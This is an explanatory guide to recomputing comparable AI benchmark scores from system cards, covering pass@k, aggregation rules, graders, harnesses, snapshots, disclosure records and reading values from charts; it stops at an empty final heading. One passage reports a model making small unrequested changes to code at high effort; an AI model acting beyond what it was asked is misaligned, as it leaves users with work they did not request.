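# Recomputing comparable benchmark scores from frontier AI system cards

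## What a published benchmark score is made of

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how the model did in tests of capability and safety. Much of it consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, with a rule for deciding whether a response is correct. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. Buyers compare scores when choosing a model, and safety researchers check them for signs of dangerous ability.

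Two developers can run the same benchmark on the same model and report different scores without either making a mistake. One may have left out some tasks, allowed more attempts, or reported the best of several results. Recomputation means trying to make these scores comparable using only published information, starting with what went into each one.

### From attempts to a percentage

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% on ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite final answers. Anthropic used a release with 49 problems, and the model tried each one four times without tools. The score therefore comes from four runs (passes through the whole set) and 196 attempts (tries at a single task). Only 179 correct answers would produce this score,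 since 179/196 is 91.3265...%, which rounds to 91.33%.

Each step in that calculation involved a choice. The developer first chooses which tasks to count. ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, has 200 tasks. Anthropic dropped 34 of them because even the original program failed too many of the hidden tests, and scored its models on the other 166.

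The number of attempts varies too, even within one system card. Anthropic's standard is an average over five runs, but the same card includes a multilingual test with a single run and a physics benchmark with sixteen attempts per problem. Averaging over more runs makes a score steadier without pushing it up or down, while reporting the best of several runs raises it.

A grader then marks the answers. It may be a program that runs unit tests (small automatic checks that code does what it should) or a second language model that reads the response. Its strictness can change the score a great deal. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer-use tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit for the checkpoints it reached and 41.7% when a task counted only if the model satisfied every checkpoint. On a benchmark of legal work, the same two methods gave 90.8% and 19.1%. Using a different language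 model as the grader can also shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank, a finding Anthropic cites from the paper on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports.

A grader also needs a rule for questions the model doesn't answer. Vals AI, an outside testing firm, ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and used an older model to answer whenever Fable 5 refused. The score was 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it was 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score measures both models together, which may well be what a customer gets, while the second measures Fable 5 with its safeguards.

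The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits through which the evaluator tests a model. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% with no tools and 86.2% once it could run code and crop the image. On GDP.pdf, which tests the reading of professional documents, it scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them, so no single adjustment for tools works across benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, left tests of agents (models that act over many steps) outside the scope of its best-practice document, partly because of extra considerations such as scaffolding design (the software that turns a model into an agent) and sandbox configuration.

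The effect of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works before it answers, is no more predictable. On the coding benchmark CursorBench, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum. On FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, it scored highest at medium effort. At higher settings it made more small, unrequested changes, and the grader failed it for them.

The last components of a score are aggregation and rounding. If subject areas or languages have different numbers of tasks, averaging over all tasks can give a different score from averaging the scores for each group. Rounding loses information. If Anthropic had reported 91% for ArXivMath, that figure would have been consistent with both 178 and 179 correct answers.

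### Notation, and five tasks scored four ways

Let N be the number of tasks in the complete benchmark (the full denominator), n the number of tasks that the developer counted, and R the number of runs. For ProgramBench, N is 200 and n is 166. For each task i, let pᵢ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The basic quantity is the average of these chances:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_N) / N

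A developer that averages over runs estimates this quantity on its own task set by dividing the number of successful attempts by n × R. Each pᵢ depends on the harness and settings as well as the model, so the same model with different tools has a different set of pᵢ.

In a toy benchmark of five tasks, a model's chances of success are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The model's pass@1 is the average of these, 2.5/5, or 50%. If the evaluator allows three attempts at each task, there are several ways to turn those attempts into one score for that task.

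- **pass@k** counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. When attempts are independent, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. For the task with a chance of 0.2, three attempts give 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.
- **Best-of-n** grades one attempt out of n, chosen by a selector that does not know which attempts are correct. (This n is a number of attempts, and has nothing to do with the n counted tasks.) The result depends on how good the selector is. In the toy case, let it choose correctly 70% of the time when the three attempts include both right and wrong ones.
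- **Majority vote**, also written cons@k, grades the most common of k answers. Let each toy task have just one tempting wrong answer, so that the right one wins if it turns up at least twice in three attempts.

| Task | One attempt (pᵢ) | pass@3 | Best-of-3 | Majority of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.999 | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| B | 0.800 | 0.992 | 0.848 | 0.896 |
| C | 0.600 | 0.936 | 0.720 | 0.648 |
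| D | 0.200 | 0.488 | 0.344 | 0.104 |
| E | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Score** | **50.0%** | **68.3%** | **56.6%** | **52.4%** |

The model is the same in every column. Extra attempts can only help under pass@k, and they help most on tasks of middling difficulty. Voting makes the model more reliable on tasks it usually gets right, but halves its chance of success on task D, which it usually gets wrong. Leaving out a task can raise the score further. A developer that dropped task E and reported pass@3 would publish 85.4% for a model whose pass@1 on the full set is 50%.

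Gaps this large occur in practice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now-standard estimator for pass@k, which draws more than k attempts per problem, counts the successes, and calculates the chance that a random batch of k would contain at least one. The paper also reports results for Codex-S, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 short Python problems. Codex-S solved 37.7% of them with a single sample per problem. When the researchers drew 100 samples per problem and submitted the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, a form of best-of-100, it solved 44.5%. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 100 samples passed gave 77.5%.

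Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as best-of-k selection by an oracle. Their practical selector scored 44.5%, compared with 77.5% for the oracle. A user can therefore achieve the pass@100 score only with some way to recognise a right answer among a hundred. In one smaller model, the best sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A developer that tunes the temperature separately for each rule is in effect reporting on two different sets of pᵢ.

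In a more recent case, Anthropic computed several measures from the same three attempts per task on Toolathlon Verified, a benchmark of 108 office and data tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% on pass@1, 88.0% on pass@3, and 71.3% when all three attempts had to succeed. Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6%, 87.0% and 73.1%. Opus 5 is ahead on every measure except pass@3, where Opus 4.8 leads by one task, far too little to rank models on. Still, a reader who saw only one of these measures could not tell that the order depends on which one is used.

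### Fixing the target

A correction converts one defined quantity into another, so readers need to decide which quantity they want before correcting anything. Official guidance for people who run evaluations follows the same order. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a draft guide that starts with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, then covers running the tests and analysing the results.

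Comparing scores on different metrics can reverse a ranking. On Toolathlon, Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 on both pass@1 (80.6% to 77.8%) and pass@3 (87.0% to 81.5%), but comparing Fable 5.1's pass@3 with Opus 5's pass@1 would put Fable 5.1 first. Fixing the metric in advance avoids this mistake and keeps readers from choosing whichever metric favours a model they prefer.

The most useful default is pass@1 on the full task set, with the harness stated. Pass@1 does not depend on how many runs a developer can make, whereas pass@k rises with k. It is also a plain average, so a reader can add missing tasks back with simple arithmetic. The full task set is the only denominator all developers share, because it is defined as part of the benchmark. The default requires only that the harness be stated, because readers cannot correct for it by calculation. If only the 86.2% score on Chartography with tools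 were public, no reader could calculate the 42.6% score without them. The best a reader can do is record the harness and avoid treating scores from very different harnesses as comparable.

This default suits someone choosing a product. It can be the wrong target in a danger test, which measures whether a model could help a person do serious harm, because the more serious error there is to underestimate the model. A person attempting a cyberattack can try many times, needs to succeed only once, and can usually tell when an exploit has worked. Pass@k is close to that situation if k is the number of attempts the attacker can make. The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes a similar point about tests of AI research ability, for which OpenAI and Anthropic allowed a single attempt although real users can often retry or pick the best of several outputs. The case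 for pass@k is weaker when the output is hard to check. The faults in a plausible laboratory protocol may take weeks to discover, so for such tasks best-of-n with a fallible selector seems the better model of what a misuser would get.

A score also depends on which snapshot of the model was tested. A snapshot is a copy of the model saved at some point in training, and developers also keep "helpful-only" versions without safeguards. Anthropic ran its chemical and biological tests on several snapshots and took some of the scores from an earlier helpful-only one, because refusals would have lowered the results. Reporting the best snapshot's score is cautious in a danger test, since the released model may still have abilities that its refusals hide. In an advertisement it would be misleading, because customers can't buy that snapshot. Product scores normally come from the released model. Anthropic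 ran its capability benchmarks on the final snapshots, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results for the final deployed version unless it states otherwise.

Developers also use different scoring rules across their own danger tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer that used pass@12 for hacking challenges, often pass@1 for self-improvement tests, and a majority vote over 32 answers for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. Each choice may be defensible, but a reader cannot compare the percentages to see which danger is nearest. The majority vote is also an odd choice if the aim is caution, because it can hide knowledge that the model produces only some of the time, as task D shows.

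Once the target is fixed, a recomputation ends in an exact value, a range, or a finding of "not recoverable". Suppose a developer reports a pass@1 of 62.5% for the toy model and says that it counted only four of the five tasks. If it adds that the model never solved the fifth, then pass@1 on the full set is exactly 50%. If it discloses nothing about the fifth task, the model's chance of solving it could be anything from 0 to 1, so pass@1 on the full set lies between 50% and 70%. That range can still settle a comparison, since a rival model with a pass@1 of 75% on the full set is ahead even if the true value is 70%. But if the developer gives neither the number of tasks nor the number of attempts, 62.5% is compatible with almost any pass@1, and the entry should read "not recoverable".

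### How much the public record leaves out

Two audits from 2026 indicate how often readers will face the less convenient outcomes. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected over 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one field from a minimal list of what someone would need to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the list contains only the temperature and the cap on output length. For agent benchmarks, it also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the evaluation. Every agent entry in the collection lacked both the plan and the limits.

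The 96.5% figure probably understates how much developers disclose, because Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards, converted data files and community contributions, which can miss what a developer explains in prose. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both a developer and an outside party, the developers' entries filled in none of the basic fields, but Anthropic's card, for example, does describe its sampling settings and number of trials in words. The figure probably also understates how hard recomputation is. The minimal list for ordinary benchmarks leaves out the number of runs and the excluded tasks, so an entry could satisfy the list and still be impossible to convert.

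They also found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had test results from only one party. A reader who doubts a score will therefore rarely find a second measurement to compare it with, and when there is one, the two often disagree.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined which benchmarks eleven developers chose to show in the launch announcements for 139 models released in 2025. It found 231 different benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. The study did not cover system cards, which tend to be much longer than launch posts, so the overlap between developers may be greater there. It also merged most variants of a metric under one label,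 counting "HumanEval" and "HumanEval Pass@1" as the same benchmark, so two developers that appear to share a benchmark may have scored it by different rules.

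## Collecting what the document says about each score

The facts about a single score are often pages apart. In Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is in a table on page 15. A footnote on the same page gives the number of runs, page 16 gives a different number of runs, and page 8 identifies the version of the model. A disclosure record collects these facts in a table, with one row for each published score and one column for each fact a reader needs to interpret it.

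Each score gets its own row, so a model tested on one benchmark at two effort levels gets two rows. The row shows the score exactly as printed, with all its decimals, because they can later help to work out how many tasks and attempts produced it.

### The fields

Four fields record how each score was calculated: the benchmark version, the tasks counted, the attempts at each task, and the rule for combining those attempts into one number. The tasks counted can differ between two scores reported side by side. On a test of finding one passage among near-copies in a text of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.1 with a fixed thinking budget and 65.8 at maximum effort, a gain of 0.7 points on the full set of problems. Some of the problems were too long for Anthropic's public interface, so a footnote adds the scores on those that fit, 71.3 and 77.8.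 The 6.5-point difference between these scores doesn't isolate the effect of extra effort, because the first covers 54 problems and the second only 29.

Four more fields describe the test conditions: reasoning effort, token limit, tools and changes to the prompt. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web, Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.69% with a limit of one million tokens per question, 69.67% with three million and 74.01% with ten million. A reader who saw only the last score, without its token limit, would overestimate the performance a customer gets on a normal token budget. The effect of these settings also varies by model, so a missing effort level matters more for some models than for others. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum on the hardest part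 of FrontierCode, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5 or 6% at every setting.

The remaining fields are the grader, the model snapshot, who ran the test, and the page where each fact appears. Developers sometimes replace a benchmark's grader. For WebArena, which tests how well models use websites, Anthropic replaced GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one part of the grading and rewrote the grader's instructions.

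The snapshot field should also show which safeguards were on. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in Anthropic's own launch table (paddo, 2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*). Its cybersecurity safeguards had intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Such safeguards can pass a task to an older model without any sign in the answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when this happened to Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch appeared only in a separate log entry, and testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored.

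A page number is of little use without the date of the document, because the document can change after publication. Two days after publishing its June card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model had done best in a business simulation, from maximum to high. It also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures. A record made on the first day would have the wrong effort level for one score and possibly the wrong model for others. The simplest protection is to save a copy of the document and record its date.

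### Stated, inferred or silent

Each field gets one of three marks. "Stated" means the document gives the fact for this score or gives a default that covers it. "Inferred" means the reader worked the fact out from something else, and the reason is recorded next to the value. "Silent" means the document gives no basis for either mark. A silent field stays empty, even when the developer's usual practice is well known, because whoever does the arithmetic would mistake a guess for a fact.

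Defaults cause the most mistakes. The caption under the main table of the Sonnet 4.6 card gives an average over ten trials "unless otherwise noted". The table's 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark, has no footnote, but the section on that benchmark, four pages later, gives five runs. The caption also lists adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, as a default, but Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no thinking budget. Readers should therefore check the benchmark's own section before treating a default as stated.

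Some values are only approximate. Anthropic says its internal finance benchmark has "~50" tasks. The record should keep the tilde, because a calculation that needs an exact denominator cannot use an approximate count.

If two passages disagree and neither is a default, the record keeps both, with their pages.

### Where to look

It works well to start at the printed score and move outwards: the table cell and its footnote, the caption, the section on that benchmark, the introductions to the chapter and the whole document, and finally the appendices and change log. Developers tend to use the introductions for statements about snapshots and about who ran the tests. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, an appendix on page 134 lists the websites that Anthropic blocked during Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, to stop the model from finding the answers online. The general defaults can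 be just as deep in a document. For the June card on Fable 5, Digital Applied found them on page 253: five trials, maximum effort, and rivals' scores copied from the rivals' own cards.

Searching the file for "trial", "run", "average", "pass@", "subset", "excluded", "effort", "snapshot" and "unless" quickly finds most of the relevant sentences. The same search is worth running on the launch post, because its table may use a different setting from the card's.

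### A worked record: Claude Sonnet 4.6

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that human engineers have checked and found solvable. The record for Sonnet 4.6's score of 79.6% looks like this.

| Field | Entry | Mark | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | SWE-bench Verified | stated | 16 |
| Tasks counted | 500 | inferred: the card gives the benchmark's size and mentions no exclusions | 16 |
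| Attempts per task | 25 or 10 | stated twice, in conflict | 15, 16 |
| Aggregation | average over runs | stated | 15, 16 |
| Effort | maximum, with adaptive thinking | stated | 16 |
| Token limit | context window of at most 1 million tokens; no limit on total use given | partly stated | 15 |
| Tools | some | inferred: an alternative prompt tells the model to use its tools more | 16 |
| Prompt changes | none for this score | inferred: the card reports the altered prompt separately | 16 |
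| Grader | – | silent | – |
| Snapshot | final, deployed version | stated, by default | 8 |
| Who ran it | Anthropic | stated, by default | 8 |

The card gives 25 trials for SWE-bench in a footnote to the table but 10 in the text on the next page, and nothing in the card shows which is correct. One of the two may be left over from an older document, since Anthropic says it kept the earlier wording wherever a method had not changed.

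The conflict has a limited effect here because 79.6% is an average of single attempts, so it estimates pass@1 with either number of runs. Twenty-five runs make 12,500 attempts and ten make 5,000, so the noise from chance variation between attempts is about 1.6 times as large with ten (the square root of 25/10). Ten is therefore the safer entry for testing whether a small lead is real. The conflict would matter much more for a score that took the best of the runs, because the number of runs would change what the score measures.

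Page 16 also gives a second score, 80.2%, which the model reached with an added instruction to use tools "ideally more than 100 times", write tests first and look for root causes. That is 0.6 points higher than the first score, or three more problems out of 500, and it is enough to move the model above OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the table lists at 80.0%. Anthropic kept the lower score in its table, which seems the right choice because nobody had tuned a prompt for GPT-5.2 in the same way. The 80.2% gets its own row, but Anthropic doesn't report two of the fields, the number of runs behind the score and the number of other prompts it tried before this one.

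Effort levels are harder to track. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the table gives 58.3% at maximum effort, and a footnote adds that the model scored 60.42% at high effort. The section on the benchmark gives only the high-effort score, which the ARC Prize Foundation, the maintainer of the puzzles, measured with 120,000 tokens for thinking. Someone who copied one score from the table and the other from the text could conclude that two testers disagreed. Readers also can't assume that the text favors one setting throughout. For OpenRCA, a benchmark of finding the causes of software failures, the text first gives 27.9% at high effort, although the model also scored 26.4% at maximum effort.

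On MCP-Atlas, a test of using several software tools together, the table lists Sonnet 4.6 at 61.3% and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 59.5%, both at maximum effort. A footnote gives Opus 4.6 a score of 62.7% at high effort, which is above Sonnet's listed score. The card has no high-effort score for Sonnet 4.6, so the two models can be compared at the same setting only at maximum effort, where Sonnet leads. Without that missing score, readers can't tell which model is better at its best setting.

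A change in prompt or grading can also produce two versions of a score. For MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, Anthropic removed the phrase "Let's think step by step" from the prompt. It also stopped reading the model's choice from the probabilities of the answer options and had another model grade the answers instead. Without tools, Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.5% under the new method. The main table compares this with 73.9% for Opus 4.6, and the section on page 35 compares it with 75.0%. The table probably kept the old-method scores for older models, since a figure caption mentions previously published results in an "old format". Sonnet 4.6 is therefore ahead of Opus 4.6 in the table but behind it on page 35, where its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 also shrinks from 11.1 points to 7.0. The page 35 comparison is the one to use because its scores come from the same prompt and grader.

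According to captions on pages 42 and 43, the multilingual scores cover only responses the software could read, and Anthropic left out "a small fraction" of calls with invalid outputs. On a test in 42 languages, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.7% and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 87.9%. If 1% of Sonnet 4.6's responses were invalid and none of Sonnet 4.5's were, counting invalid responses as wrong would lower Sonnet 4.6's score to 88.7 × 0.99, or 87.8%, erasing its lead. Nothing in the captions suggests that the fractions differed this much, but the lead is small enough to depend on them, so the record has to mark the fraction as not stated.

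The snapshot field is hardest to fill in for danger tests. Page 8 states that every evaluation used the final, deployed model unless otherwise specified. But page 11 states that "many" of the dangerous-capability evaluations used whichever snapshot scored highest, out of several with safety training, one without safeguards, and the release candidate. It doesn't identify which evaluations these were, so the page 8 default can't be assumed for any danger test. Unless the section on a particular test names its snapshot, the field should read "silent". The field matters because choosing the highest-scoring snapshot tends to raise the score.

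The scores of rival models need their own rows because other people often ran those tests. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, OpenRCA's creators supplied the rivals' results on that benchmark, and the data-science platform Kaggle ran the Gemini and GPT models on the search benchmark DeepSearchQA. For the long-text test described earlier, Anthropic took most rival scores from an outside site, Context Arena. At the shorter of the two lengths, the cell for GPT-5.2 contains two values, 63.9 from Context Arena and 70.0 from OpenAI's launch post. Sonnet 4.6 scored above 90, so it leads GPT-5.2 with either value, but the gaps between leading models are often smaller than the six points between these two values.

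Even when one party appears to have tested every model, the settings may differ. On the multilingual tests, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's models ran at their default reasoning efforts, high and medium respectively, while the newer Claude models ran at maximum effort and Sonnet 4.5 had a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on one of these tests at maximum effort than with no thinking, so the effort column matters for all of these models.

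### The documents of autumn 2026

The same details can be collected from newer documents, though different ones are missing. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of benchmark scores for five models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to its notes, the default was to run each model at its highest available effort, with safeguards on for the Anthropic models. The page doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts for any row, and it refers readers to the system card for methods.

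Several of its labels need interpreting. For example, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on "OSWorld 2.1 (offline set, partial)", where "partial" could mean that Anthropic used part of the set or that it gave partial credit. Older scores suggest partial credit, because Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% in this row, and on the previous version of the benchmark it scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without. The right entry is "partial credit, inferred", with the reason beside it.

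The CyScenarioBench row cannot be used to compare developers. The table lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on this cybersecurity test, but according to a footnote, each lab's scores come from tasks unique to that lab. Adjusting for effort or attempts cannot correct for this difference. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the leader depends on the metric. Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders mark against a list of criteria, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons.

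The page also shows why a record needs to name the source document for every score. It lists Fable 5.1 at 44.8% on Chartography without tools, while Anthropic's September card lists the same model at 42.6%. The page does not explain the difference. A reader who measured Fable 5.2's improvement from the September score would get a gain 2.2 points larger than the one calculated from Anthropic's table.

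Anthropic, a competitor of Google, published the Gemini 4 Carbon figures on this page. It marks Carbon's 41.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 as a medium-effort score, next to 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at "xhigh" effort. It doesn't say why Carbon is an exception to the highest-effort default, or who ran the test. Until Google or the benchmark's creators publish a document with those details, the row should name Anthropic as the publisher and leave the tester blank.

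Even when a card names an outside tester, the record needs to show who reviewed the results and which snapshot was tested. Anthropic's system card for the 5.2 models includes a summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The record should have "METR, reviewed by Anthropic" under who ran the test and "early" under snapshot.

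The card gives more detail about some human studies, including raw counts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise thought it would have been impossible to finish within 16 hours without the model. Readers can calculate from these counts that one changed answer would move the result by more than six percentage points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is clearer about how its safety tests handle safeguards and repeated attempts. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on the model alone, without the extra filters that customers encounter, and ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. For attacks that unfold over a conversation, the card counts the model as successful only if it resists all n of the attacker's attempts. The attacker therefore needs only one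 success in n attempts, just as a model needs only one in k under pass@k. The card is less helpful on the size of the tests. It explains how OpenAI chose the main set of difficult conversations and what counts as safe, but not how many conversations there are.

OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. The snapshot field for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaces, should therefore read "possibly later than launch", and the launch-day score should go in a separate row. The change log records that OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding a misconfiguration.

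Launch posts tend to give less detail. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, without giving the number of attempts, the effort level or the tools used. A score of 100% is especially hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because it could mean that the model solved every task every time or that it solved every task at least once in several tries.

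### What reporting standards ask for

Researchers have proposed standards that would make much of this work unnecessary. STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for the chemical and biological danger tests in developers' model reports. It covers the number of test items, the scoring method, the model version and how it relates to the released one, the active safeguards, and the number of runs with a measure of uncertainty. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, is a shared file format for results from many sources. It has fields for who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, the model's settings and the definition of the metric, and it can hold results for individual tasks. The Evaluation Cards schema of Reuel and colleagues, whose audit found many incomplete entries, checks results against a short list of settings needed for a rerun.

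These standards serve different purposes, and rerunning a test requires different information from recomputing its score. The Evaluation Cards list includes temperature because nobody can repeat a test without it. But temperature is almost no use for recomputation because, like effort, tools, prompts and graders, it helps a reader judge whether two scores are comparable, but not convert one into the other.

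The most important fields are the ones used to calculate the score, which are the aggregation rule, the tasks counted and the attempts per task. The aggregation rule probably matters most, because without it 80% might be a pass@1 or the best of many tries, even if the number of tasks is known. The tasks counted come next, along with a list of exclusions and the reason for each. The number of attempts matters less for a plain average, as with SWE-bench, than for pass@k or a best-of score. STREAM covers these fields better than the Evaluation Cards list does, though STREAM's scope is narrower.

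The Sonnet 4.6 card gives both 25 and 10 as the number of SWE-bench runs, and a checklist that asked only whether Anthropic had disclosed the number would miss the conflict. A file format with a single field for that number would have forced Anthropic to choose one. Item-level results would help more. With a file showing which attempts at each task succeeded, a reader could count the runs, see the exclusions and calculate pass@1 or pass@k directly.

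## Reading values from charts

Developers sometimes publish a result only as an unlabelled bar or a point on a line, which leaves no number to copy into that row of the disclosure record. A reader can often recover the score to within half a percentage point by measuring the image. Measuring is a last resort, because the exact number may be available elsewhere.

### Looking for the number first

The first places to look for a charted value are the text, the tables and the change log. For example, the Sonnet 4.6 card has a figure of BrowseComp scores. Anthropic gives the highest score to two decimals in the change log and names the figure it belongs to, so that point doesn't need to be measured.

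If the chart is on a web page, the next place to look is the page's code, since browsers often draw charts from a list of numbers stored there. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) wanted to show a bar chart from the benchmark's official site, but its bars had no values, so he asked Claude, working in his browser, to add them. Claude took the exact values from the chart's stored data and drew them above the bars. Gemini 3 Flash had 75.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 75.6%, a gap of one task in 500 that is easily lost when measuring a screenshot.

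A chart in a PDF may be a vector graphic, which stores each bar as a shape with coordinates, or a raster image, which is a grid of pixels. Zooming in shows which it is, because vector edges stay sharp while raster edges turn into blocks. Free vector editors such as Inkscape display the position and height of a selected bar. If the axis is 300 units tall and the file stores positions to a hundredth of a unit, a 100-point scale can be read to about 0.003 points. That is precise enough to distinguish scores that differ by a single task in almost any benchmark, provided the developer plotted unrounded scores.

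Readers can also ask the developer for the values. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, suggests in its handbook that reviewers do this when they find results only in figures. Puljak (2016) warns in *Extracting data from figures using software*, a training presentation for such reviewers, that these requests seldom succeed.

### From pixels to percentage points

If only an image is available, the reader needs two points on the axis with known values, usually the lowest and highest labelled tick marks. Let their pixel positions be y₀ and y₁ and their values v₀ and v₁. A bar whose top is at pixel position y then has the value

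value = v₀ + (y − y₀)(v₁ − v₀) / (y₁ − y₀)

Most image software counts pixel rows from the top, so the 0% tick might be at row 700 and the 100% tick at row 100. A bar whose top is at row 289 would then have a value of 0 + (289 − 700)(100 − 0)/(100 − 700), or 68.5%.

The axis in this example covers 100 points in 600 pixels, so one pixel is worth about 0.17 points. If the bar top and both ticks are each misplaced by one pixel in the worst directions, the errors add up to two pixels, or 0.33 points, for any bar that ends between the ticks. The error grows for bars that end above or below the ticks, so the ticks used for calibration should be as far apart as possible.

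WebPlotDigitizer, a widely used free tool, does this arithmetic. *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted* (Turner, Korevaar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps for a graph with two axes. The user loads the image, chooses the plot type, and clicks the outermost tick marks on each axis. They then click the centre of each data point and save the results as a table. On a line without markers, the user clicks the line at the horizontal position they want to read.

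In a stacked bar chart, clicking the top of an upper segment gives the height of the whole stack up to that point, so the reader has to subtract the segments below it.

### Axes, edges and error bars

The formula still works on a truncated axis, one that doesn't start at zero, as long as v₀ is the value printed at the lower tick. Truncation also allows finer readings, because an axis from 60% to 90% over the same 600 pixels gives 0.05 points per pixel, less than a third of the earlier figure. Judging by eye can mislead, though. A bar that reaches halfway up this axis stands for 75%, and one that looks twice as tall as its neighbour may be only a few points ahead. If the axis has a break, both calibration ticks must be on the same side of it as the bar's top.

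Charts that plot scores against cost or tokens often have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances multiply the value by the same factor instead of adding the same amount. The formula still works if the reader replaces v₀ and v₁ with their logarithms and converts the result back. On an axis from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, the midpoint is about 31,600 tokens, while the ordinary formula would give about 500,000. If that axis is 600 pixels long, one pixel is about 1.2% of the value anywhere along it, so the reader should state the error as a percentage of the reading.

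A reader can use a third tick to check that the formula is right. If the axis is calibrated from the ticks at 0 and 100, the tick at 50 should read as 50. The review *Quercetin exhibits multi-target anti-allergic effects in animal models* required at least three calibration points for every graph and compared the readings with any numbers printed in the original articles. Comparing readings with printed numbers works well for system cards because their charts often label some of the bars.

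Drawing software smooths edges by blending colours, a technique called anti-aliasing, so the top row of pixels in a bar may be a paler shade. If that row is 40% bar colour and 60% background, the true edge is 0.4 of the way up the row. A simpler rule is to place the edge where the colour is halfway between bar and background, and to do the same for the ticks. The resulting error is at most half a pixel. Where a bar has an outline, the middle of the line is usually the better estimate of the bar's height. Enlarging a screenshot makes clicking easier but adds no detail, whereas zooming in on the original page before taking the screenshot sometimes does.

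To measure an error bar, the reader finds the values at both ends and takes the distance of each from the main value. In Puljak's demonstration, the main value is 6.54 and the ends are at 6.99 and 6.00, so the bar extends 0.45 upwards and 0.54 downwards. If the original bar was symmetrical, the mismatch comes from the reading. But intervals for scores near 0% or 100% are often lopsided by design, so a mismatch there may be real. The reader also needs a caption that defines the bar, because a 95% interval extends about twice as far as one standard error and the reader can't otherwise tell which one the chart shows.

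### Using the task count

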